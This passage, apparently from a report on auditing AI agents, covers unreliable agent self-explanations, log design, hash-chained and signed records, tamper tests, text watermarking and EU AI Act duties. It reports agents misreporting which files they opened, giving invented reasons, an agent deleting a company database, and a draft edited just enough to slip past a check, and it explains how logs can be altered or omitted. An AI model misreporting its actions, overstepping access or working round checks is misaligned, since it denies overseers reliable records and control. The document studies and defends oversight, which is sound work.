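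The harder problem is grading, because someone has to judge whether a confession is honest before rewarding it. If the model writes that nothing went wrong, and checking this is as hard as checking the original work, training may reward whatever the grader finds believable. A confession can also cover only what the model has access to. In the email case, the agent might confess that it skipped the check on recipients' names, but if it has no information about why it put the wrong customer's details in the draft, it can't reveal the reason. A model that is rewarded for confessing may give a reason anyway.

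### People invent reasons too

A fair objection is that human explanations have the same defect. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent preferred the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. The human counterpart of the second model is an outsider who has only heard the situation described, and Nisbett and Wilson also argued that such outsiders' guesses often match people's own accounts of what influenced them.

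The clerk who sent the wrong email might believe she picked the wrong file because she was rushed, when the real reason was that the two files had similar icons. Nobody should treat her explanation as a direct record of what happened in her brain, and it would be unreasonable to demand such a record from an AI system when no person can provide one.

Human and AI accounts still differ in some ways. The shoppers were wrong about one subtle influence, but they knew which pair they had picked and that they had looked at all four. Agents in Smyth and colleagues' test misreported which files they had opened, though people also claim to have read documents they only skimmed. The clerk also remembers things that nobody wrote down, such as her supervisor telling her to clear the queue by five. An agent questioned a week later generally relies on the transcript and any saved notes, and the provider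 may have replaced the underlying model since. The clerk can also lose her job for lying, which gives her a reason to check before she answers.

The agent is easier to investigate than the clerk in one respect, because engineers can rerun its task from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person. They can restore the files and run the same instruction a hundred times with the suspicious note in the customer's record and a hundred times without it. If the wrong details appear in 40 drafts with the note and none without it, the note is a very likely cause, whatever the agent says. Reruns cannot prove what happened in the original run, though.

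### A lead to check

The agent's explanation of the email is still useful. It takes a minute to get, and it contains a specific claim, that the search tool matches on surname, which an engineer can test that afternoon. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) similarly uses models' predictions about their own behaviour as a source of hypotheses for an auditor.

A convincing confession from an AI system may lead people to stop looking for other causes. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to tell which of several answers a teenager had written, then had to explain their reasoning once they learned the truth. DeepSeek V4 used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions, far more than any other model. It was also the least accurate of the six and the most confident. A fluent diagnosis does not make an explanation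 more credible. If PocketOS had stopped at the agent's list of its own failings, it might have rewritten the agent's rules and left the all-powerful token in place.

The wording of the question also matters. Asking "Why did you delete the database?" invites an apology, while asking for every step that touched the volume, and every setting that allowed it, invites an answer an engineer can use. Mao and colleagues tried instructing agents to have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. With two of the models, this cut the severity of false confessions by more than half. It may also help to put the same question to a model that took no part. If that model gives the same explanation, the company knows that the explanation is only a reading of the transcript. If it gives a different one, the engineer has a second lead.

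AI can do some of the checking too. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the session's records. It caught 87 per cent of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. It can check only claims for which the records contain relevant evidence. PocketOS could check a full record of the session to see whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before it ran the command. No record would show whether the agent had "guessed" that the volume belonged to the test environment, so anyone writing up the incident should attribute that sentence to the agent or leave it out.

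## What a record must contain to show what an agent did

Even a very long log of an agent's work may not show whether anyone approved a particular email. Whether a log is good enough depends on the questions people will later ask, so Nian and colleagues start with the verdict an auditor has to reach and work backwards to the evidence needed to support it.

They use three similar words for different things. Accountability means that an auditor can reach that verdict, auditability is the property of the system that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened. The company can start auditing on the day a complaint arrives, but by then it is too late to make the agent auditable. Later analysis can't recover a detail that the software never recorded and that left no trace in what survives.

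The verdict has five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is the context in which it happened, ν is whether the action complied with a stated rule, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. An auditor needs all five. Protecting the record is a separate problem, because a log can contain every necessary entry and still be forged.

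### Two logs of one email

Nian and colleagues complicate the case of the leaked email. An automatic check blocked the agent's first email. The agent then changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the new version.

The details that follow are imaginary. Customer 2081, Ms Hughes, has asked about her bill, and customer 5316 has the same surname. A thin log might record only the tools that the agent used successfully:

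| Time | Tool |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | search_customers |
| 10:02:14 | open_record |
| 10:02:15 | open_record |
| 10:03:01 | send_email |

A full log of the same minute has eight entries. Each entry also gives the agent's version and the operator it was working for.

| Step | Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:05 | Instruction | Operator 17: "Answer the billing query from customer 2081" |
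| 2 | 10:02:11 | Search | Searched for "Hughes", found 2081 and 5316 |
| 3 | 10:02:14 | Record opened | Customer 2081, all fields |
| 4 | 10:02:15 | Record opened | Customer 5316, all fields |
| 5 | 10:02:31 | First attempt to send | Draft 1 (full text) to 2081; blocked because it contains an account number |
| 6 | 10:02:48 | Second attempt to send | Draft 2 (full text) to 2081; passed the check, held for approval |
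| 7 | 10:02:59 | Approval | Operator 17 approved draft 2 |
| 8 | 10:03:01 | Email sent | Draft 2 to 2081 |

Draft 1 contained the account number, address and balance of customer 5316. The agent removed only the account number in draft 2, so Ms Hughes learned where another customer lived and how much that customer owed.

| Question | Thin log | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent send an email? | Yes, at 10:03:01 | Yes, at 10:03:01 |
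| Whose records did it open? | Can't tell | 2081 and 5316 |
| What did the email disclose? | Can't tell | 5316's address and balance |
| Did a check block an earlier attempt? | Can't tell | Yes, over an account number |
| Did a person approve the email? | Can't tell | Yes, operator 17 |
| Why did the agent use 5316's details? | Can't tell | Can't tell |

Anyone reading the thin log would think nothing unusual had happened. Nian and colleagues point out that an auditor who can't see the blocked attempt can't tell a clean run from one in which the agent found a way round a rule.

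### Scoring a log

To score the third part of the verdict, compliance, an auditor needs some rules. Suppose the company has four:

1. The agent may email customers only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m.
2. An email must not contain an account number.
3. The agent may open only the record of the customer it is answering.
4. A person must approve each email before the agent sends it.

Nian and colleagues define a main measure for each of the first four parts of the verdict. The thin log does badly on all of them:

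| Part | Measure | Thin log |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Action coverage rate: relevant actions in the log ÷ relevant actions taken | 4 ÷ 8 = 50% |
| Context | Lifecycle phase coverage: phases visible in the log ÷ phases that occurred | 2 ÷ 6 = 33% |
| Compliance | Policy decidability rate: rules that the log can settle ÷ all the rules | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |
| Responsible party | Attribution completeness: relevant actions with a complete chain of responsibility ÷ relevant actions taken | 0 ÷ 8 = 0% |

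The six phases are the instruction, the research, the blocked attempt, the retry, the approval and the sending. The thin log records only the research and the sending. It is enough to check whether the agent followed rule 1, but not the other rules, because it gives the time of the email but not its contents. It is not enough to check rule 3 because the agent could have opened the same record twice. The chain of responsibility for the email runs from the mail tool to the agent to operator 17, but the thin log includes only the tool.

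Each main measure has a companion measure. A log that lists every action but gives few details would score 100 per cent for coverage, so record fidelity measures what share of the necessary details the entries contain. If the company needs the time, the tool, the account used, the input and the output, and the log gives only two of these, its fidelity is 40 per cent. Similarly, a missing phase might be one step long or a thousand, so gap burden counts the steps in the missing phases. Here, four steps are missing. The other two companion measures are the delay before a breach becomes detectable and the average length of the chain of responsibility.

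The full log scores 100 per cent on all four main measures. The email complied with rules 1, 2 and 4, and the agent broke rule 3 when it opened the record of customer 5316. No company rule forbade the agent from sending one customer's address to another, so an auditor could give this log a perfect score and still miss what the complaint was about.

The company could add a rule that no email may contain details from anyone else's record, and software could use the full log to check that the agent followed it. But Nian and colleagues deal only with rules that a machine can check this way. They leave open how to handle a rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", which the agent could break without copying anything from a record. For instance, it could mention "the bakery two doors down from you" to someone who knows the baker.

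These scores are hard to use when the log is the only record. We know the thin log covers half the relevant actions only because the full log shows there were eight. After a real incident, a company with the thin log would have four lines and wouldn't know how many were missing. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem: their measure of phases doesn't by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. The scores are therefore most useful before deployment, when engineers can watch test runs by other means and compare what they saw with the log.

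A company also has to decide what score is good enough. Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if its scores meet thresholds chosen for that deployment, but they don't say where to set them. A company that set its thresholds low enough could call even the thin log adequate.

### One missing field

Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts on a rule: the agent complied, the agent violated it, or the record is not enough to decide, which they write as ⊥. Each rule requires certain fields, and it can be decided only if the entries that could bear on it together supply them all. The paper's most useful result follows from this condition. If even one required field is missing from all of those entries, the verdict is ⊥, however many events the log contains.

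Rule 4 requires a person to approve each email before the agent sends it. To show that the agent complied, an auditor needs to know which draft the person approved, which email the agent sent, and when each happened. The thin log has no approvals, which could mean that nobody approved the email or that somebody did and the software didn't record it.

Suppose the company improves the log by recording the time of every approval and the name of the approver, but not which draft she approved. Over a month the log shows 10,000 emails and 10,000 approvals. The operator may still have approved one email twice and another not at all, so the matching totals don't show that every email was approved. Another year of entries would not help, because none of them would identify the approved draft.

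Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, and it depends on what "required" means. If the log showed only 9,000 approvals for the 10,000 emails, and each approval covered one email, at least 1,000 emails must have gone out without approval. An auditor could establish this by counting, without knowing which draft each approval covered. So others may still be able to show that a company broke a rule even when a missing field prevents the company from showing compliance.

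The proposition also covers only what can be established from the log alone. If the log doesn't show which draft operator 17 approved, the company can still ask her, and she may remember or have kept a copy. But the company then has to rely on her memory and honesty for something software could have looked up in a second if the field had been recorded.

### What existing agents record

It is hard to say how often real agents keep records this poor, because the best-known figures count security weaknesses instead. Nian and colleagues, some of whom helped to write a program called Agent Audit, report the results of using it to scan the code of six well-known open-source agent projects. The program reported 617 weaknesses and classed 269 of them, or 44 per cent, as critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

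They argue that a system with unchecked inputs can't produce trustworthy records, and that projects without basic security are unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit. That is plausible, but how secure an agent's code is may not indicate how fully it logs its actions. The program also analysed the code without running it, so nobody compared a log with what an agent had done. And the six projects are not typical of what companies use. Generative Agents, for example, simulates human behaviour, and MLAgentBench tests how well AI systems do machine-learning experiments.

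The raw number of findings may also be too high. When the researchers ran a later version of the program on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them (90.4 per cent) as likely false alarms. Most of these arose because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions, so the false-alarm rate for the six projects could be quite different. The program placed 134 of the original 617 findings in its highest confidence category.

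The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep an agent's inputs, outputs and timings. Fewer record its reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. One cause is that software can copy an input as it passes, but someone has to set up the log to record who allowed each action. The survey covers systems described in research, which may differ from those that companies run.

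Records are particularly weak on approvals. *Right to History* (2026) gives the example of LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. Developers can use it to make an agent pause until a person decides whether to let it continue, but the pause leaves no verifiable history. A company could require a person to approve every email its agent sends and still be unable to show later that anyone had approved them.

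Customers could ask about this before buying such software. Nian and colleagues want developers to publish an "Auditability Card" with answers to six questions. The first five correspond to the parts of the verdict, and the sixth asks what happens if logs are missing. The card would not prove that the answers were true, but having to disclose that they do not record approvals might lead some developers to start recording them.

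### Approvals given months earlier

The full log goes back only as far as operator 17. It doesn't show who allowed an agent that looks people up by surname to write to the public. That decision came long before 10:02 on the day of the email, so even a perfect log of the run would not include it.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record that covers a system's whole life. The record shows which model an organisation chose, how the organisation adapted and tested it, when the system was put into use and what changed afterwards. Alongside these technical events, the record has three kinds of entry for human decisions. An approval permits something, a waiver sets aside a normal control, and an attestation is a person's statement that, for example, testing is complete. Each entry shows who made the decision, why,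 what it covers and any conditions.

In the email case, such a trail might show the approval for appointment reminders in March, the change to the search tool in May, and no new approval when the agent took over billing queries in June. The customer whose address leaked would probably learn more from this than from the name of the operator on duty.

An investigator needs both kinds of record and a way to connect them. Ojewale and colleagues give models and deployments permanent identifiers for this purpose. If each entry in the run's log includes these identifiers, the investigator can look up which version of the search tool the agent used and who authorised it. Their trail includes some information about individual requests, such as how long a reply took, but Nian and colleagues observe that it has no entries for an agent's tool calls, retries or delegation to other agents.

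Ojewale and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for her income. The bank can use the audit trail to establish which version of the chatbot was running, its settings, and who approved its release and on what terms. It still has to study its other logs and interview staff to learn why this customer received bad advice.

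The reasons an approver enters are a form of testimony. She gives them before anyone knows that something will go wrong, so they may be more reliable than her recollections after a complaint. But if a company demands a reason for every approval, approvers will often enter only "reviewed, OK".

### Proposed standards

An international scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to non-binding guidance on what agents should record. Under this guidance, developers should log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, as well as its reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating system should keep their records consistent. The influence of retrieved information is much harder to record than the rest. Software can easily record that an agent opened a file,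 but it can't record in the same way how the file influenced the agent.

Under the guidance, developers should also let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. That would help operator 17, the user in this case, but not customer 5316, who never used the agent and may not know it exists.

More detailed proposals have gone to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) sets out a format with twelve required fields, including the time, the agent's version, the type of action and its outcome, which can be "denied" or "escalated" as well as "success". A log in this format would therefore have an entry for the blocked draft.

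Another required field records whether the software wrote the entry before or after the action. An entry written afterwards can document that an email was sent, but it can't prove that any check came first. Sharif would therefore require an entry before the action whenever an agent's decision ends in a refusal or a referral to a person. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the software would have to write an entry before the agent sent any message.

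Some questions would be harder to answer from this log than from the full log of the email, because Sharif forbids companies to store the text of inputs and outputs in it, to protect privacy. They instead store a hash, a short code computed from the text. Someone who has kept the email can check that it matches the code, but nobody can work out the email from the code. An auditor with only this log might see that a check had passed draft 2, but could not confirm that the draft contained no account number. Sharif lets companies keep the text in a separate system with tighter access. The full log includes the text, so it contains another copy of the leaked data.

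The format has seven types of entry, none specifically for a person's approval. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, another proposal to the IETF, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) treat an approval as a change in what the agent may do. In their example, an agent with permission to read a user's calendar asks to write to it as well, and the user approves. The entry records the permissions before and after, the time and the user. From a series of such entries, an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

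That would not be quite enough for rule 4. If the entry showed only that operator 17 had given the agent permission to send email, an auditor could not tell whether she had approved draft 2 or some other text. Kühlewind and Birkholz link such entries to records of what passed between the user and the agent, so the company would have to make sure those records included the draft.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also deal with work that passes through several companies. A user asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Each company would record its own part, and a shared identifier would link the entries, so that she could find out where her request went wrong and whom to ask for a refund. They admit that this fails if one of the companies refuses to record its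 part.

Neither proposal is an adopted standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and Sharif submitted the first version of this one as an individual in March 2026. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them, and the IETF warns readers in its standard wording to cite them only as "work in progress".

### What the full log leaves out

Even the full log doesn't show why the agent put customer 5316's details in the email. The agent may have treated the two records as belonging to one person, or it may have used whichever record it opened last, and every log entry is consistent with both explanations.

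The second draft is just as hard to interpret. The agent removed only what the check had flagged. If a clerk had done this, her managers would ask whether she was trying to obey the rule or evade it.

A company could also log the agent's written reasoning, but that reasoning often omits things that influenced what the agent did. Some researchers try to reconstruct missing reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues note that such a reconstruction is an inference, which makes it less direct evidence than the log entries it is based on. Ojewale and colleagues similarly note that an audit trail can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another.

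A full log makes an explanation easier to test. It preserves the instruction, the records and the version of the agent, so engineers can repeat the task with the two records opened in reverse order. If the drafts then contain Ms Hughes's own details, the agent was probably using the last record it opened.

Engineers can't rerun the operator's decision. She approved draft 2 eleven seconds after the agent submitted it. If the email was 180 words long, most people would need about 45 seconds to read it, so she probably didn't read it all. But the log doesn't show what she thought she was approving. Her screen may have displayed only the recipient and the first two lines. Or she may have noticed the balance and assumed it was Ms Hughes's.

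The company could add fields that record what her screen displayed and whether she scrolled down, or make her tick a box to confirm that she had checked the email against the customer's record. The tick would be a statement from her, and she might make it as quickly as she approved the email. Someone would still have to ask her what she understood.

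## Whether the record itself can be trusted

The full log lists operator 17 as the person who approved the email. Suppose she denies it and tells the customer's lawyer that the entry originally listed operator 23. In an ordinary database, anyone with the right access could have changed the number without leaving a trace. The company has an interest in the answer, so the lawyer will want a way to check the entry without relying on the company's word.

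### A chain of three entries

Sharif's proposed format stores hashes in place of an email's text, and hashes can also reveal changes to a log. A hash function turns any piece of data, from one word to a whole database, into a code of fixed length, and the same data always gives the same code. NIST calls the standard functions secure because nobody can feasibly find data that match a given hash, or two different pieces of data with the same hash. Changing one digit in a log entry will almost certainly change its hash.

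A toy function shows how this protects a log. It multiplies the previous entry's hash by 7, adds all the numbers in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits of the result. The first entry has no predecessor, so the function uses an agreed starting value, here 50.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft 1 blocked | 7 × 50 + 1 = 351 | 51 |
| 2. Operator 17 approved draft 2 | 7 × 51 + 17 + 2 = 376 | 76 |
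| 3. Draft 2 sent to customer 2081 | 7 × 76 + 2 + 2081 = 2615 | 15 |

If a manager changes "17" to "23" in the second entry, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 51 + 23 + 2 = 382, so the hash should be 82, but the log has 76. If the manager corrects that to 82, the third entry no longer fits, because its hash should now be 57 but the log has 15.

Real systems work the same way with a much stronger function. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives a typical formula, which in simplified form is

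hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two, and SHA-256 is one of NIST's standard hash functions. The toy function is far too weak for real use, because "Operator 16 approved draft 3" would also give 76.

But the manager only has to change the last hash from 15 to 57 to make the whole chain consistent again, and the check then finds nothing wrong. Anyone who controls the entire chain can do this, even if it is very long, because a computer can recalculate the hashes quickly.

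The remedy is to give the latest hash to an outsider before any dispute. If the company's auditor received "three entries, last hash 15" on the day of the email, a chain that ends in 57 will not match it. The auditor doesn't need to see the entries. In the 1990s a company called Surety began printing a weekly hash in the *New York Times*, where nobody could change it. An outside copy of a hash protects only the entries that existed when the copy was sent.

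### Signatures and levels of protection

A signer computes a digital signature from the data with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient can also use the signature to show a third party who signed the data. An intruder who gains access to the log but not the private key can change the log and recalculate its hashes, but can't sign the new version.

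However, a company that holds the signing key can rewrite the chain of entries and sign it again. When software signs every entry automatically, no person has vouched for any of them.

Nian and colleagues rank records on a scale of four levels. The last column shows what remains possible at each level.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | No way to verify the record | Anyone with access can change it unnoticed |
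| 1. Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | Outsiders must trust whoever runs the storage |
| 2. Hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks the later links | The owner can recalculate the chain |
| 3. Signed | Outsiders can verify the record without the original system | Whoever holds the key can rewrite and sign again |

The scale has no level for giving a hash to an outsider, but an unsigned chain whose latest hash is with the auditor may be stronger evidence than a signed log that only the company holds. If the company first signs its log on the day of the complaint, the signature can show that nobody has changed the log since, but the manager could have changed it the day before.

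### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods for disputes between organisations that don't trust each other's records. Its software adds each of an agent's actions to a hash chain. After every 100 actions, it builds a Merkle tree by combining their hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one hash is left. It hashes this together with the previous batch's final hash and publishes the new hash on a public blockchain.

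With a Merkle tree, a company can prove that one entry is genuine without showing the others. It would give the customer the approval entry and seven hashes from the tree, and she could use them to calculate the published hash. The details of each action stay off the blockchain, encrypted under separate keys, so the company can disclose one action at a time.

The researchers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 actions at ten positions. A plain log exposed none of the changes. A hash chain exposed every reordering and nine in ten edits and deletions. It missed those made to the last entry, because each entry in this design contains the hash of the one before it and nothing follows the last. The batches exposed those changes too.

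Neither the chain nor the batches caught one kind of cheating, in which a company keeps two versions of its log and shows a different one to each side in a dispute. Each version is consistent, so nobody can detect the trick by examining only one. Comparing them with the published hashes exposed the false version every time. That result is expected from the mathematics, so these tests mainly show that the software works as designed.

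At the prices the researchers assumed, publishing the hashes for 100,000 actions in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the system takes one action a second, batches of that size leave the latest 100 seconds open to rewriting. Batches of 1,000 would cost only 23 cents on the cheaper network, but would leave about 17 minutes open. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a blockchain may be unnecessary if the parties already agree on somebody to trust, as they might on an auditor in the email case.

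### The cost in time

Recording an action this way took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging. Nian and colleagues report a longer delay for Aegis, a tool some of them built, which intercepts each of an agent's tool calls and checks it against the company's rules. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls. That figure covers the whole interception, including the rule check, so it doesn't show how much time the signed record adds. The delay is still tiny compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to reply.

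Making an agent wait until its record is safely on disk slows it down. Shaw tested Oathpost, a system that saves each decision to allow or refuse a tool call before announcing it. Each customer organisation has one chain of entries, and each new entry waits for the one before. On a laptop, one chain could handle about 58 decisions a second while answering 99 per cent of them within half a second. That would be plenty for an agent that answers billing queries, but perhaps not enough for thousands of agents sharing a chain.

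### False entries

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with aider, a program that runs an agent by passing messages between the model and its tools. Such programs usually write the log too. They added a hash chain to aider and then made it falsify its own log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. One log ended with an invented report that the software's tests had passed. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

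Careful reading is not a reliable way to detect an altered log. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs, subtle enough that a strong model shown both versions could not pick out the altered one. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs as altered, along with 5 per cent of the clean ones. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the clean ones.

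An accurate entry can mislead too. When Shaw made parts of Oathpost crash, freeze or slow down, 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second deadline, when an agent's software would have stopped waiting. If a company sets that software to block any call that isn't answered in time, the log will show permission for actions that never happened.

### Missing entries

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm that says a person approved every external email with an attachment that its agent sent in March. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It contains three such emails, but the mail server recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the log doesn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

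Zhao also proves that the agent's log could never have supported the firm's claim by itself. Consider two possible versions of March:

- The agent sent three emails, all with approval.
- The agent sent the same three emails and a fourth without approval, and its software never logged the fourth.

The claim is true in the first version and false in the second, but the log is identical in both, including its hashes, its signatures and any copies stored externally. A method that uses only the log must therefore give the same result for both, and it will be wrong about one of them if that result is that the log supports or contradicts the claim. The only safe conclusion is that the log can't settle whether the claim is true.

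Disproving the claim is easier. It takes one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete list of approvals, kept by someone else, that doesn't include that email.

A record can omit things without anyone trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding program, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the program rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that the program had rejected and left out replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and that nothing in the logs suggested anything was missing.

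Crashes can also remove entries. Some databases can be set to confirm that they have saved something before it reaches the disk. Shaw crashed a database five times with this setting on and lost seven decisions that it had already confirmed. Every chain still passed the check, because removing the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

Numbering events can expose some omissions. In a design called *HANSARD* (2026), separate recorders number each event on the channels they watch, so a lost event leaves a gap in the sequence. This doesn't reveal events on a channel that no recorder watches, because those events never get a number.

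### Who keeps the record

A hash chain also doesn't show whether the record's keeper was independent of the party under scrutiny. Dai and colleagues examined 16 programs for running agents and found that each program was the only writer of its own log, and that 13 kept nothing an outsider could check.

Their remedy is to keep a second record. They placed a recorder between the program and the model, and also logged every process that started and every file that changed. Software then compared this record with the program's own log, looking for events missing from the log and for log entries with no matching event. In a test whose rules they had fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

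Recording in two places also caught a more elaborate deception. The researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log of messages to the model, so the log contained the same falsehood. The separate record of processes still showed the failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

But the company would normally run the second recorder too, and could rewrite both records. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, which a company can't alter, and found that they matched the recorder's copies exactly.

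Whether such a record counts as independent depends on what it is used to prove. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, the request went to the cloud provider Railway, whose servers PocketOS did not control. Railway's log is therefore good independent evidence that the agent sent the command. It is less independent as evidence of whether Railway had warned customers how much its access tokens could do, because that question concerns Railway's own conduct.

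### When only the text survives

Sometimes there is no log to protect, as when a team of agents writes a report together and somebody pastes it into an email without any record of which agent wrote which part. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) hide that information in the choice of words.

A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one, usually from among the highest-scoring. In this method, each agent has a secret key. The key and the preceding tokens determine small changes to the scores, which make some tokens slightly more likely and others less likely. The text still reads normally, and on two sets of mathematics problems the changes had no significant effect on accuracy.

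In a simplified version of the method, the key favours half of the available tokens at each step and raises the chance of picking one of them from 50 to 60 per cent. In a passage of 400 tokens, an auditor would expect about 240 favoured tokens if the agent had that key, and about 200 (seldom more than 220) if it did not. The real method scores a moving window of 64 tokens against every agent's key and marks a change of author where the best match changes.

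With teams of four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8 and 86.7 per cent of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, asked to work out which agent wrote what from the text alone, each got fewer than a third right. Older ways of marking text, adapted to the same task, got about 74 to 84 per cent right, so most of the benefit comes from having any hidden signal.

In a second, harder experiment, the researchers took transcripts of agent teams that had failed at a task, removed the agents' names, and asked a small language model which agent was to blame. With the hidden signal, the model chose correctly in only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of cases, depending on how they asked. Without the signal, it chose correctly in 0 to 4.2 per cent, but those transcripts no longer identified anyone, so it had almost no evidence to use.

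This method can't replace a log. Somebody must give every agent a key before it writes anything, and the auditor needs the full list of keys. Rewriting weakens the signal, and replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text cut accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. The researchers did not test it against anyone trying to remove or forge the signal.

In the email case, an auditor with only the text and the keys might find that one agent wrote the greeting and another wrote the paragraph with the wrong address. The text would not show which customer records either agent had opened or whether operator 17 had approved the draft.

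## Legal duties to keep logs, report incidents and not mislead

A company could use existing tools to keep a full and trustworthy record of the email. In most places, no law about AI would stop it from keeping only the four-line log and deleting that after a week. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, has the most detailed rules on the subject, but its duties to keep logs do not apply yet.

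### What the AI Act requires of logs

The Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices (listed in Annex I) and AI for certain uses in eight sensitive areas, among them hiring, credit and policing (Annex III). Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's monitoring during use.

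The Act specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Because the Act requires only inputs that led to a match, the log may contain no trace of a person the system failed to recognise. This protects passers-by but makes missed matches hard to investigate.

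For every other system, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. If an agent assessing loan applications kept a log as thin as the four-line one, an inspector could argue that the log did not serve the three purposes, but could not point to a missing required field. Nian and colleagues showed that a lot can depend on one such field.

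Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. If an agent runs entirely on the provider's servers, the deployer may control very little of the log. Neither article clearly covers a third company such as Railway, whose servers received the command to delete PocketOS's database.

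Six months is short enough that a company could delete the log of a 30 June email at the end of December, before many people would have found a lawyer. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator in the third year might be able to read how the system was designed but not what it did.

### Incident reports and misleading answers

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes that the system probably played a part. The deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes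 aware of the incident, 10 days if somebody died, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the threshold for "serious" as vague.

The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later, which seems sensible when engineers are still working out what happened. It must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. For example, engineers who learned of the email might want to repair the search tool that afternoon, which could make it impossible to rerun the task under the original conditions. The provider does not need the authorities' permission to make such a change.

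Supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" to an authority can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under the rule reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. For smaller companies, the limit is whichever is lower. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €500 million, compared with the roughly $2.1 million that Cruise paid in total.

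However, this rule covers information supplied in reply to a request. Cruise left the dragging out of a report it had to file whether or not anyone asked. A provider that did the same in an Article 73 report could argue that the rule did not apply, and Article 73 is not on the Act's main list of provisions that carry fines. Member states set their own penalties for other breaches, so the outcome might depend on the country.

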